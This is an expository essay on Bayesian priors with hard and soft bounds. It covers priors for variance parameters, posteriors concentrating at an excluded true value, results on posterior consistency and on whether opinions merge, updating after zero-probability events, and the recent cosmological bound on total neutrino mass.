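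*A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) recommends a boundary-avoiding prior, which has zero density at σ = 0 and rises in a straight line from there. The simplest version is proportional to σ. Suppose the likelihood is highest at 0 and falls off like a normal curve with standard error s. The posterior is then proportional to σ × exp(−σ²/(2s²)), which is highest at σ = s. The estimate therefore moves from zero to about one standard error away, which is still consistent with the data. The paper adds that this estimate is close to the posterior median under an uninformative prior.

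A boundary-avoiding prior doesn't exclude any interval next to zero, but it can make small values improbable. Stan's guide suggests a gamma distribution with a density proportional to σe^(−σ/10), which gives values below 0.1 a probability of 0.00005. An exponential distribution with the same mean, 20, peaks at zero and gives them 0.005. The gamma density is zero at σ = 0 and rises almost linearly near there. Lognormal and inverse-gamma densities are also zero at σ = 0, but they stay almost flat at first, which practically rules out very small values even if the data support them.

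In *Penalising model component complexity*, Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014) treat σ = 0 as the simplest version of the model. They argue that a prior with zero density there "forces overfitting", because the posterior will favour differences between groups even if there are none. They instead recommend an exponential prior on σ, whose density is highest at zero. The user sets its scale by choosing a value that σ is unlikely to exceed. For example, a 1% chance that σ is above 1 gives a density of 4.6e^(−4.6σ).

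However, judging a prior by its density at exactly zero can be misleading, because the probability it gives to a range of small values matters more. The inverse-gamma prior in the schools example has zero density at σ = 0, so it counts as overfitting by this definition. But it pulled the estimates towards no difference between schools, because its peak is at 0.045 points, which is practically zero for a test scored in hundreds of points.

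The two recommendations also serve different purposes. Chung and colleagues want a single estimate when a σ of zero is implausible. They agree that priors with a peak at zero can work very well when averaging over the whole posterior. Simpson and colleagues want to keep a complicated model from producing estimates of differences that don't exist. For the coin machine, someone who reports the full posterior has little reason to use a prior that avoids zero.

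Even then, small values of σ can slow the sampler down. If σ is close to zero, all the coins must have nearly the same bias, so the region the sampler has to explore becomes extremely narrow. In *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), Gelman suggests excluding a range of values next to zero when we know enough about the scale of σ. A density that falls to zero only at the endpoint wouldn't be enough. He also considers splitting the problem into two models, one with σ equal to zero and one with σ well away from it, which resembles a spike and slab with a gap between them.

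A more drastic shortcut is to fix σ at one value chosen from knowledge of the subject, which gives every other value probability zero. Gelman says in *Pinning the group-level variance parameters to speed computation for hierarchical models* (2026) that he often recommends this. He finds that the estimates for the groups often change little, as long as the value isn't so small that the differences between groups disappear or so large that the estimates become very noisy. But the data can no longer change the estimate of σ, so the method suits someone who wants to know each coin's bias rather than how much the machine's coins vary.

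## What happens when the true value lies outside the prior's range

Suppose somebody is sure that a bent coin can't favour heads, and uses a prior for its probability of heads that is flat from 0 to 0.5. The true probability is 0.7, and the coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. The prior density at 0.7 is zero, so the posterior density there is also zero. Nearly all the posterior probability ends up just below 0.5, because those values fit the data best among the ones the prior allows.

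### Confidence in the wrong answer

The likelihood is proportional to θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰. The slope of its natural logarithm is 70/θ − 30/(1 − θ), which is 80 at θ = 0.5. The posterior density 1/80, or 0.0125, below the limit is therefore a little over a third of its value at the limit. The posterior mean is 0.489, and θ has a 95% probability of being above 0.467.

If the proportion of heads stays at 0.7 for n tosses, the slope at 0.5 is 0.8n, so the typical distance from the limit is about 1.25/n. This table compares the result with the posterior from a flat prior on the whole range:

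| Data | Mean, prior flat from 0 to 0.5 | Standard deviation | Mean, prior flat from 0 to 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.489 | 0.011 | 0.696 | 0.045 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.4988 | 0.0012 | 0.6996 | 0.014 |
| 7,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.49988 | 0.00012 | 0.69996 | 0.0046 |

The bounded prior gives a wrong estimate with a smaller standard deviation than a prior that includes the true value, so someone who saw only the two estimates and their standard deviations would probably trust the wrong one. A hundred times as many tosses normally make the posterior standard deviation ten times smaller, but when the posterior is concentrated at a hard bound, the standard deviation becomes about a hundred times smaller.

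As with any truncated prior, the bounded posterior is the part of the full posterior that lies within the bounds, divided by that part's probability. With the prior that is flat from 0 to 1, the posterior probability that θ is below 0.5 after 70 heads in 100 tosses is only about 0.00003. Dividing by such a small number is a sign of trouble, but the number doesn't appear in the final posterior.

### The closest allowed value

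Statisticians measure how badly a value of θ fits the true process with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the data's true probability divided by their probability under θ. For one toss of a coin with a bias of 0.7, this is

D(θ) = 0.7 × log(0.7 ÷ θ) + 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ (1 − θ))

The divergence is 0 at θ = 0.7 and positive everywhere else. It is 0.082 at θ = 0.5, 0.090 at 0.49 and 0.184 at 0.4. The value at 0.5 equals about 0.36 decibels, which is the average evidence per toss for a bias of 0.7 over a bias of 0.5.

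The difference between two divergences gives the average evidence per toss for one wrong value over another. For 0.5 over 0.49, it is only 0.0082, but it accumulates. If 70% of the tosses are heads, the data are 2.3 times as probable under 0.5 as under 0.49 after 100 tosses, about 3,600 times after 1,000, and more than 10³⁵ times after 10,000. The posterior therefore concentrates at the limit of the prior's range.

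Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended this kind of result to models with infinitely many unknowns. They proved that the posterior concentrates near the allowed distributions with the smallest divergence from the truth, and derived the rate. Their theorem requires the smallest divergence to be finite and the prior to put enough probability near the distributions that attain it.

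The allowed value with the smallest divergence is not always the one closest to the true value of θ. Suppose the true bias is 0.7 and the prior allows only biases up to 0.5 and from 0.9 upwards. Both limits are 0.2 away from the true bias, but the divergence is 0.082 at 0.5 and 0.154 at 0.9, so the posterior concentrates at 0.5.

Two values can also tie for closest to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior allows only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of around 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favor of one value. But the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so someone using this prior will alternate forever between near certainty in 0.6 and near certainty in 0.4. Berk gave an example of the same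 general problem, in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over the asymptotic carrier, the set of values where it concentrates.

A wrong model can still estimate some quantities correctly. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression model that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the true relationship between the variables. In the coin example, the model can't recover the quantity that the person wants to estimate, because the prior excludes its true value.

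### What full support guarantees

In 1949, the mathematician Joseph Doob proved a theorem about consistency, the property that the posterior almost surely concentrates around the true parameter value as data accumulate. The theorem applies whenever different parameter values give different distributions of data. It guarantees consistency only for true values in some set with prior probability 1. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof.

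Consistency can still fail on a set with prior probability zero. For someone whose prior is flat from 0 to 0.5, that set includes every bias above 0.5. Since they give those values no probability, the theorem implies that they should be certain they will learn the true bias, whatever it is. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that someone whose prior puts all its probability on one value will never learn that a different value is true.

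Miller thinks critics overstate the importance of such examples. If the prior is chosen to have positive density everywhere, the exceptional set has total length zero. But he accepts that Doob's theorem doesn't determine whether any particular value belongs to that set.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, state that for a coin with probability of heads θ, the posterior is consistent at a value of θ if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around that value. With a flat prior from 0 to 1, the posterior will therefore converge to a true value of 0.7, even though 0.7 itself has prior probability zero. The same holds for smooth models with finitely many parameters, where the true value only has to be in the prior's support.

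With infinitely many parameters, having the true value in the prior's support doesn't guarantee that the posterior converges to it. Diaconis and Freedman's simplest case is a die with a face for every positive whole number, where each face has its own unknown chance. For this die, Freedman constructed a prior in 1963 that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but whose posterior converges to a different distribution.

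A simpler prior shows how this can happen. Suppose the true chances of the faces are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The prior gives half its probability to a wrong distribution, with chances of 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. It divides the other half among shortened versions of the truth, each with the right proportions up to some highest face and no chance of any face above it. These versions get arbitrarily close to the truth as the cut-off rises, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

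But each shortened version is ruled out as soon as a face above its limit comes up. After 1,000 rolls, the highest face so far is usually around 11, so only versions that allow at least 11 faces remain. Suppose the prior weights of the versions shrink in proportion to 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻²⁷ and so on. The remaining versions then had a total prior probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁷⁰⁰⁰. The rolls raise their odds against the wrong distribution by a factor of only about 10⁵¹, so the wrong distribution is still far more probable, and further rolls widen the gap.

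In the 1960s, Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that rules this out. The prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. All the shortened dice fail this test, because a distribution that gives a possible outcome probability zero has an infinite divergence from the truth. For a coin with a bias strictly between 0 and 1, biases close to the true one have small divergences from it, so any prior with full support satisfies Schwartz's condition.

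Some statisticians objected to Freedman's prior because constructing it requires knowing the true distribution, as *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) notes. Diaconis and Freedman admitted that Freedman had built his early examples "with malice aforethought", so they looked for priors that people might really use. In one of their examples, a statistician estimates an unknown quantity from measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. The error distribution is given a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, centred on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

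For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate doesn't converge to the truth, although the ordinary mean or median would. With many measurements, it is too high by a fixed amount about half the time and too low by the same amount the other half. This happens because the estimate is essentially the same as one that assumes Cauchy errors from the start. Under that assumption, two wrong values fit equally well, one on each side of the truth, as 0.4 and 0.6 did for the fair coin.

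Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a mistake he has seen while reviewing other people's work. An analyst uses a Dirichlet prior centred on a guess at the unknown distribution. The guess counts as α observations, so after N real observations it gets a weight of α/(α + N). The analyst doesn't know what α should be, and gives it a prior as well.

Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet prior put all their probability on separate points, which implies that some observations will be exactly equal. Continuous data contain no such ties, and their absence shifts the posterior toward larger values of α, which give the guess more weight. If the prior on α is exponential, α grows in proportion to N, so the guess never loses its influence. When that prior has a mean of 1, Linero's formula gives the guess a weight of about 32% however much data arrive.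 The posterior converges to the guess if the prior on α is half-Cauchy, and to the truth if it is half-normal, which has a thinner tail.

These failures should not worry someone estimating the bias of a coin. In *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) argue that such failures are "essentially self-inflicted" in models with finitely many parameters. If the prior satisfies Schwartz's condition, the failure requires a model whose densities oscillate faster and faster around the true one, and nobody could build such a model without knowing the true density in advance.

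### Whether two people will come to agree

Excluding a range of values also affects whether people with different priors will agree after seeing the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains its condition. If every event with probability zero for Bob also has probability zero for Ann, then Ann should be certain that their probabilities for all future events will converge. If the converse also holds, Bob should be certain of this too.

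Suppose Ann's prior for a coin's probability of heads is flat from 0 to 0.5, and Bob's is flat from 0 to 1. Ann excludes every value that Bob excludes, so she is certain that they will come to agree. Bob is not, because he gives a probability of 1/2 to values that Ann has ruled out. If the true value is 0.7, Bob's probability of heads on the next toss will approach 0.7, while Ann's will approach 0.5. Bob will become almost certain that the long-run proportion of heads will be above 0.5, but Ann will remain certain that it won't.

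*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition on events with probability zero is essentially necessary for this kind of agreement. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart show that under a weaker condition, a person must be certain that the two people will end up either in agreement or polarised. Bob's prior gives each of these outcomes a probability of 1/2.

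Polarisation in this sense does not always lead to different predictions. Suppose Carol puts half her prior on θ = 0.5 exactly and spreads the rest evenly from 0 to 1. If the coin is fair, Carol will become almost certain that the long-run proportion of heads is exactly 0.5, while Bob, who started with a flat prior, will always give that claim probability zero. Yet their probabilities for the next toss, or the next thousand, will converge. They will continue to disagree only about whether the proportion is exactly 0.5, which no finite number of tosses can settle. Ann's prior, by contrast, leads to bad predictions because it gives probability zero to a whole range of values.

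People's probabilities can also move apart temporarily when nobody has given any possibility zero probability. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt from earlier work, two people give a claim G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and agree that an unrelated coin is fair. Both therefore give probability 0.5 to "G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails". When the coin lands heads, their probabilities for this statement become 0.1 and 0.9. Further evidence about G could bring them together again, but no evidence from tosses can bring Ann and Bob together if the bias is 0.7.

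### Checking the model's predictions

Ann can't clearly see the problem from the posterior, but she can see it by checking how probable the data are under her prior's allowed values. Even if θ is 0.5, the best-fitting value her prior allows, the probability of 70 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 0.00004, and it is smaller for every lower bias.

A predictive check turns this into a general method. Ann draws a bias from her posterior, simulates 100 tosses with it, and counts the heads. She repeats this many times and compares the simulated counts with the real one. Only about one simulation in 50,000 would produce 70 or more heads.

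Ann could also look at P(data), the number that Bayes' rule divides by. The probability of exactly 70 heads is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ under her prior and 1/101 under Bob's, which is about 18,000 times as high. She needs the comparison because a low P(data) means little on its own. With a million tosses, every possible number of heads would have a probability of about one in a million under Bob's prior.

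The shape of the posterior is another clue. If Ann had seen 50 heads in 100, her posterior would also have peaked at 0.5, but its average distance from the limit would have been about 0.04. After 70 heads, that distance is 0.011. When a posterior is pressed against a bound and is much narrower than the amount of data can explain, this suggests that the bound mostly determines its shape.

A predictive check can detect only failures that affect the statistic it compares. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 times in a row and then tails 30 times. Bob's model will pass a check on the number of heads, because his posterior is centred near 0.7. But his model assumes that the tosses are independent, which would give about 41 switches between heads and tails. The data contain only one. Bob's model is misspecified because no value of θ matches the process that produced these data, so widening the prior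 wouldn't help.

Ann can replace her prior with one that covers the whole range and recalculate the posterior from the original 100 tosses. To do this, she has to decide that her prior was a mistake, because applying Bayes' rule to her old credences wouldn't produce the new prior.

Another approach is to change the updating rule. Bayes' rule is equivalent to choosing the distribution that minimises the sum of its average misfit to the data and a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to values the prior excludes. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas, 2025) studies rules whose penalty has an upper limit. It proves that, under suitable conditions, the result converges to the best-fitting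 values whatever the prior was, because enough data will outweigh the penalty.

One such penalty for Ann is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It can't exceed 1. Suppose she has seen 14 heads in 20 tosses and gives the penalty a weight of 1. Staying below 0.5 worsens the fit by at least 20 × 0.082, or 1.6, which is more than the largest possible penalty, so it is better to leave the prior's range. But the total variation distance is the same for every distribution outside that range, whether it is spread out or not. Unless Ann restricts the choice of distributions, the best one puts all its probability on exactly 0.7, so she becomes certain of the bias after 20 tosses. Bob's prior and the ordinary rule give a much more sensible result from the same data, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation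 of 0.10.

### Results that the model rules out

Under Ann's prior, 70 heads was very improbable but not impossible. But if the coin lands on its edge, that outcome has probability zero for every value of θ in a model with only heads and tails, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

An exact waiting time of 4 minutes also had probability zero, but short intervals around it had positive probability. The edge has no such intervals that could be narrowed down to it, and its likelihood is zero for every parameter value.

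Ben, a contributor to the statistics forum Cross Validated, argues that any posterior is equally coherent after a result that had a prior probability of zero. Two people with the same prior could therefore legitimately reach different conclusions after seeing the coin land on its edge. He calls this a "feature" because it lets them escape from a model that made a bad prediction. The probability axioms allow this. A person's prior must equal the average of their possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, and the edge has a weight of zero, so its posterior doesn't affect the average.

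The philosopher Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, considers the same freedom and explains what it would cost. If everyone may revise their credences as they like after such an event, shared evidence no longer has to bring them together, and it becomes harder to explain why science is objective. He doesn't recommend a single solution, but he argues that the usual ways of avoiding the problem don't work for long:

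- People could start with a positive credence in every possibility, using infinitesimals if necessary. But after someone becomes certain that the first toss was heads, their credence that it was tails is zero. If they later find that they misread the coin, they face the same problem again.
- They could decide in advance what to believe given each possible event, including those with probability zero. Earman objects that this only tells people to choose some policy, without saying which one. After they have used it once, their new credences contain new zeros, and they have to choose again.
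- They could avoid ever becoming certain of their evidence. Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence averages a person's old conditional credences, using their new credences in the possible results as weights. Earman jokes that people would have to make their observations by dim candlelight. The rule also fails for the edge, because it needs a conditional credence given the edge, which a model without an edge doesn't supply.

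The alternative is to enlarge the model. Let ε be the chance that the coin lands on its edge, and let θ be the chance of heads when it doesn't. The likelihood of y heads, z tails and k edges is then proportional to

εᵏ(1 − ε)ʸ⁺ᶻ × θʸ(1 − θ)ᶻ

If the priors for ε and θ are independent, the posterior for θ depends only on the heads and tails. Someone who has seen 70 heads, 30 tails and one edge can therefore keep the posterior for θ they had before the edge. In practice, people also ignore the edge and toss again.

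The enlarged model still needs a prior for ε, and the data constrain it only weakly. After one edge in 101 tosses, a flat prior gives ε a mean of 2/103, or about 2%. A Beta(1,999) prior, which treats edges as rare, gives 2/1,101, or about 0.2%. The person should choose the prior they would have had if they had thought of the edge before the first toss, and then apply it to all 101 results. This is hard to do honestly once they know the results, but it is better than choosing any posterior they like. Someone who saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and then one edge could coherently conclude that θ was probably 0.1, but they would be discarding good evidence for no reason.

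Economists have studied more general rules for people who discover new possibilities. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. If heads and tails had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the person now assigns 0.01 to the coin landing on its edge, the others become 0.693 and 0.297. The rule doesn't determine how probable the edge should be.

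Keeping the ratios is right if ε and θ are independent, but discovering a new possibility can also provide evidence about the old ones. Suppose that thick coins are more likely to land on their edges and are also harder to bend. Landing on an edge is then evidence that the coin is thick, and so that θ is closer to 0.5. The ratio of the probability of heads to that of tails should change, and calculating by how much requires a model that connects thickness with bias.

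Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule in 2012 that covers both impossible results and very improbable ones. A person assigns a probability to each of several candidate priors and uses the most probable one. If a result's probability under that prior is below a chosen threshold, the person updates the probabilities of the candidates, switches to the one that is now most probable, and applies Bayes' rule to it. Suppose Ann uses her own prior, has Bob's as a second candidate, and sets the threshold at one in a thousand. The probability of the 70 heads under her prior is far below that. They are 18,000 times as probable under Bob's prior, so Ann switches unless she originally considered her own prior more than 18,000 times as probable as his.

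Ann also has to choose how to describe the evidence. Under her prior, every exact sequence of 100 tosses except 100 tails in a row has a probability below one in a thousand. Almost any result would therefore trigger a test based on the exact sequence, including results that fit her prior well. She can also switch only to a model that allows what happened. If all her candidate models allow only heads and tails and the coin lands on its edge, they all have a likelihood of zero, and she has to invent a new one.

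## Deciding whether a zero is a modelling choice or a logical commitment

Ann's prior, flat from 0 to 0.5, gives probability zero to the range of biases above 0.5. She may be certain that the coin doesn't favour heads. More likely, she thinks the coin can't favour heads if she is right about how it was made, and she could be wrong about that.

### A zero inside a model

Suppose Ann believes that the coin came from a machine that can only bend coins towards tails. Call this claim M. She has a credence of 0.95 in M, and if M is false she has no idea what the bias is, so she would use a flat prior from 0 to 1. Her overall credence that the coin favours heads is then

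P(θ > 0.5) = P(θ > 0.5 | M) × P(M) + P(θ > 0.5 | not M) × P(not M)

which comes to 0 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. "θ is above 0.5, given M" has probability zero, but "θ is above 0.5" does not.

Now the coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. This result is about 18,000 times as probable if M is false as if it is true, so Ann's credence in M falls from 0.95 to about 0.001, and her credence that the coin favours heads rises to 0.999. Given M, the probability that θ is above 0.5 is still zero. Similarly, a standard die has probability zero of showing a 7, so anyone who sees a 7 should conclude that the die isn't standard.

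If Ann is instead certain of M, the bounded prior describes everything she believes about θ. That certainty commits her to attributing the 70 heads in the first 100 tosses to chance, and to offering odds of billions to one against 600 or more heads in the next 1,000. Few people who use a bounded prior would offer those odds. They are better understood as reporting what follows if the model is right, so Ann's posterior mean of 0.489 is her estimate of θ given M.

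A weakness of this reading is that statisticians seldom state their credence in their model or what they would believe if it were false. Without these numbers, they can't use Bayes' rule to decide when to give the model up, so they have to rely on predictive checks and their own judgement.

Some people hold that any exclusion that data can't overturn violates Cromwell's rule. Suppose someone says that a coin's probability of heads must lie between 0 and 0.01, and the coin then lands heads ten times in a row. The best-fitting allowed value is 0.01. One could defend this estimate as an honest use of prior information, but no further run of heads could raise it past 0.01. In practice, anyone would drop the restriction after enough heads. But a prior that gave values above 0.01 a little probability would lead to the same conclusion through Bayes' rule, without a change of model.

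This is good advice for a limit like 0.01, because the model already assigns the data a probability on the other side. It can't work for everything a model excludes. In both Ann's and Bob's models, the coin's bias stays the same from toss to toss, and nobody can list every way it might change, let alone give each a prior probability. So some zeros will always be conditional on a model, and it helps to know which zeros one could remove.

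### Testing a bound

Three questions help to sort bounds:

1. Does the quantity keep its meaning beyond the limit?
2. Does the model give the data a probability there, so that a likelihood exists?
3. Could any data make us think that the true value is beyond the limit?

| Bound | Meaning beyond it | Likelihood beyond it | Data that could change our minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin's bias is at most 1 | None | None | None |
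| A runner's time for 100 metres is above 0 | None for a duration | None for a duration | None |
| A runner's time for 100 metres is at least 9 seconds | A faster run | Yes | A faster run, reliably timed |
| A bent coin's bias is at most 0.5 | A coin that favours heads | Yes | A long series of tosses, mostly heads |
| The variance of coins' biases is at least 0 | None for a variance, but a covariance can be negative | Only for the covariance | Results that alternate too often |

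No result could show that a coin's probability of heads, θ, is 1.3. Very strange results might persuade us that the coin has no fixed θ, but then we would abandon the model rather than move θ past 1. An upper limit of 0.5 on θ, however, is a claim about the coin, and 70 heads in 100 tosses are strong evidence against it.

A runner's time can't be negative, but a measurement of it can be if one clock records the start of the race and another records the finish. If the second clock is 15 seconds behind the first, a ten-second run produces a difference of −5 seconds. A model of the difference between the readings therefore needs to allow negative values, even though a model of the runner's time does not.

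Times ruled out by physics are an intermediate case. A runner who covered 100 metres in less than about a third of a microsecond would have to travel faster than light. Such a time still has a clear meaning, and a model of timing errors would assign the data a probability given that time. It is excluded by a very well-tested theory, not by the definition of a duration. Giving these times probability zero is therefore a modelling choice, though it does no harm in a model of a race.

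### When a variance is really a covariance

The variance of the coins' biases is a harder case, because the same number can be a variance in one model and a covariance in another. Suppose a machine bends many coins and someone tosses each coin twice, scoring 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If a coin's two tosses are independent given its bias θ, the probability of two heads is the average of θ² over the coins. The covariance between the first and second scores is this average minus the square of the average θ, which is the variance of the biases.

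Suppose 1,000 coins are each tossed twice, and 200 land heads twice, 200 land tails twice and 600 land one head and one tail. Half of all tosses are heads, so the covariance between a coin's two tosses is 0.2 − 0.5² = −0.05, which cannot be a variance because it is negative. Identical fair coins would produce about 500 splits, and any variation between the coins would make splits rarer. A count of 600 is more than six standard deviations above 500.

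A model with a hard bound at zero will imply that the coins are almost identical. A better explanation is that the two tosses of each coin aren't independent. For example, the person may turn the coin over before a feeble second toss, which makes the opposite result more likely. Allowing a negative covariance reveals this dependence, which the bound would hide.

With only ten coins, a negative estimate could easily arise by chance. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) recounts how Hill drew attention to this problem in 1965, with examples in which the usual unbiased estimator of the variance between groups can be negative. Bayesian statisticians dealt with it by choosing priors that allow only positive variances. This makes sense if the groups differ and noise has hidden the difference.

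*To Vary or Not To Vary* (2024) describes the other approach, which averages over the individual effects (here, the coins' biases) and keeps only the covariance they produce. Zero then lies inside the allowed range instead of at its edge, so a statistician can check whether an interval for the covariance includes zero, or calculate the probability that the covariance is positive.

The covariance still has a lower limit, and this one is logical. If each of n tosses of a coin has variance v, and each pair of tosses has covariance c, the variance of the total score is nv + n(n − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c must be at least −v/(n − 1). For two tosses with v = 0.25, the limit is −0.25, and reaching it would require every coin to land heads once and tails once. In more complicated models, such restrictions can make it difficult to sample from the posterior.

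We can't infer how the individual coins behave from a negative covariance alone. *Discussion of Likelihood Inference for Models with Unobservables* (2010) shows that many models of individual effects lead to the same covariances, including some that extend the usual assumptions to allow a negative variance component. We can't distinguish between these models using the data, so any conclusion about a particular coin's bias depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the tosses.

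### Leaving a little probability beyond the limit

If a limit is a modelling choice, a soft bound can usually replace it with little loss. Suppose Ann gives 0.999 of her prior to biases up to 0.5 and 0.001 to biases above it, spread evenly within each half. Her density is 1.998 below 0.5 and 0.002 above.

The probability of 70 heads in 100 tosses is about 0.0198 averaged over the upper half and 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ averaged over the lower half, a ratio of about 36,000. So her posterior odds that the coin favours heads are

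(0.001 ÷ 0.999) × 36,000 ≈ 36

which is a probability of about 0.97. Her posterior mean is 0.69, compared with 0.489 under the hard bound. This table shows how other priors respond if 70% of the tosses are heads:

| Prior probability that θ is above 0.5 | After 7 heads in 10 | After 35 in 50 | After 70 in 100 | After 140 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | nearly 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.99999 |
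| 0.000001 | 0.000008 | 0.0004 | 0.035 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the prior probability from one in a thousand to one in a million costs fewer than 100 extra tosses.

The soft bound does little harm if Ann was right about the coin. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the probability that the chance of heads exceeds 0.5 is still 0.001, because the data fit both halves of the range equally well. After 40 heads, it falls to about 0.00002.

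A soft bound can use a smooth density instead of a step. In *Some Containment Prior Models*, Michael Betancourt chooses two limits and a small probability beyond them, then solves for a smooth distribution that matches. For a coin whose bias is probably between 0.4 and 0.6, leaving about 1% on each side gives a prior close to Beta(67,67). A soft bound with thin tails like these can still strongly influence estimates from small samples. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior mean is only 0.585, because the prior density falls steeply beyond 0.6. After 700 heads in 1,000, it is 0.676, and it continues to approach 0.7 as tosses accumulate at the same rate of heads.

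### Neutrino masses below zero

Cosmologists have recently had to decide how to treat a lower bound on the total mass of the three types of neutrino, which are very light particles, because their data favour values close to that bound. The bound comes from experiments on Earth, which show that neutrinos change type as they travel. This requires them to have mass, and the experiments measure the differences between the squares of the three masses. If the lightest neutrino has no mass, the other two have masses of about √0.0000749 ≈ 0.009 electronvolts (eV) and √0.002513 ≈ 0.050 eV, so the total is at least 0.059 eV. The experiments also allow an "inverted" ordering, with two heavier neutrinos of nearly equal mass, for which the minimum total is 0.10 eV.

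Cosmologists estimate the total mass by a kind of subtraction. Neutrinos behaved like radiation in the early universe but count as matter today. The cosmic microwave background (CMB), which is light left over from the early universe, shows how much ordinary and dark matter there is without neutrinos. Galaxy surveys help to show how much matter there is in all. One of these is the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, whose second data release covers more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. In cosmologists' usual units of density, the relation is

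total neutrino mass = 93.14 eV × (density of all matter − density of ordinary and dark matter)

The total matter density is about 0.142 in these units, and neutrinos with a total mass of 0.06 eV would contribute only 0.0006 of that 0.142. A 1% error in the total matter density changes the estimated neutrino mass by about 0.13 eV, enough to make it negative.

In *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape*, Elbers, Aviles and colleagues (2025) combined DESI's distances with CMB data, using a prior on the total neutrino mass that was flat from 0 to 5 eV. Under the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy is constant, they found a 95% probability that the total mass is below 0.0642 eV. The posterior was highest at exactly zero and looked like the tail of a curve centred below zero.

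Cosmologists extended the neutrino mass parameter to negative values to see the part of the curve that the positive-mass prior cuts off. *No νs is Good News* (2024) did this using neutrinos' effect on gravitational lensing, the bending of the CMB's light by matter. Massive neutrinos make matter less clumped, which weakens the lensing, so a negative value means stronger lensing than massless neutrinos would give. Without the positive-mass prior, the mass estimate was −0.16 ± 0.09 eV.

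Elbers and colleagues used a parameter that extends all the cosmological effects of neutrino mass to negative values, including the effect on the universe's expansion. The parameter equals the ordinary total mass when positive, and its prior was flat from −5 to 5 eV. The estimate was −0.101 eV, with a 68% interval from −0.157 to −0.054 eV. This conflicts with the minimum total mass of 0.059 eV at three standard deviations, and other measures of the conflict gave between 2.7 and 4.0.

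Elbers and colleagues treat a negative value as a sign of unknown errors in the data or of new physics, possibly unrelated to neutrinos, rather than as evidence that neutrinos have negative mass. Negative values have a likelihood because they built a model that assigns one, but below zero the parameter no longer represents a mass.

### How the bound changes the limit

A bound at zero hides the conflict and also affects the published upper limit. Elbers and colleagues also used a method without a prior. For each possible mass, they adjusted the other quantities to fit the data as well as possible, then extended the resulting curve below zero. The curve was close to a normal likelihood centred on −0.036 eV with a standard deviation of 0.043 eV. This centre is less negative than −0.101 eV because they extrapolated it from positive masses.

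About 20% of the area under such a curve lies above zero. A flat prior starting at zero keeps only that part, 95% of which lies below 0.064 eV, matching the published Bayesian limit. If the centre moved to −0.1 eV and the standard deviation stayed the same, the limit would fall to about 0.04 eV. The tighter limit would look like a more precise measurement, although the data would be no more informative and would agree less well with any possible mass.

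Something similar happened with real data when Elbers and colleagues added detailed information about galaxy clustering to DESI's first data release. The standard deviation barely changed, from 0.056 to 0.053 eV, but the centre moved from −0.052 to −0.063 eV and the upper limit fell from 0.064 to 0.053 eV. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) similarly explains a tighter limit in a model with changing dark energy by saying that the posterior is probably "hiding" in the negative region.

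The limit also depends on where the prior starts. For the same DESI and CMB data, Elbers and colleagues report:

| Lowest total mass allowed | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 eV |
| 0.059 eV, the minimum from experiments | 0.105 eV |
| 0.10 eV, the minimum for the inverted ordering | 0.135 eV |

Someone who accepts the experiments on Earth should start the prior at 0.059 eV, because those experiments rule out smaller totals. Starting it at zero keeps the cosmological result separate, so it can be compared with the experiments. Neither prior shows the full conflict. With a frequentist correction for the boundary at zero, the upper limit is 0.053 eV, which is below the experimental minimum.

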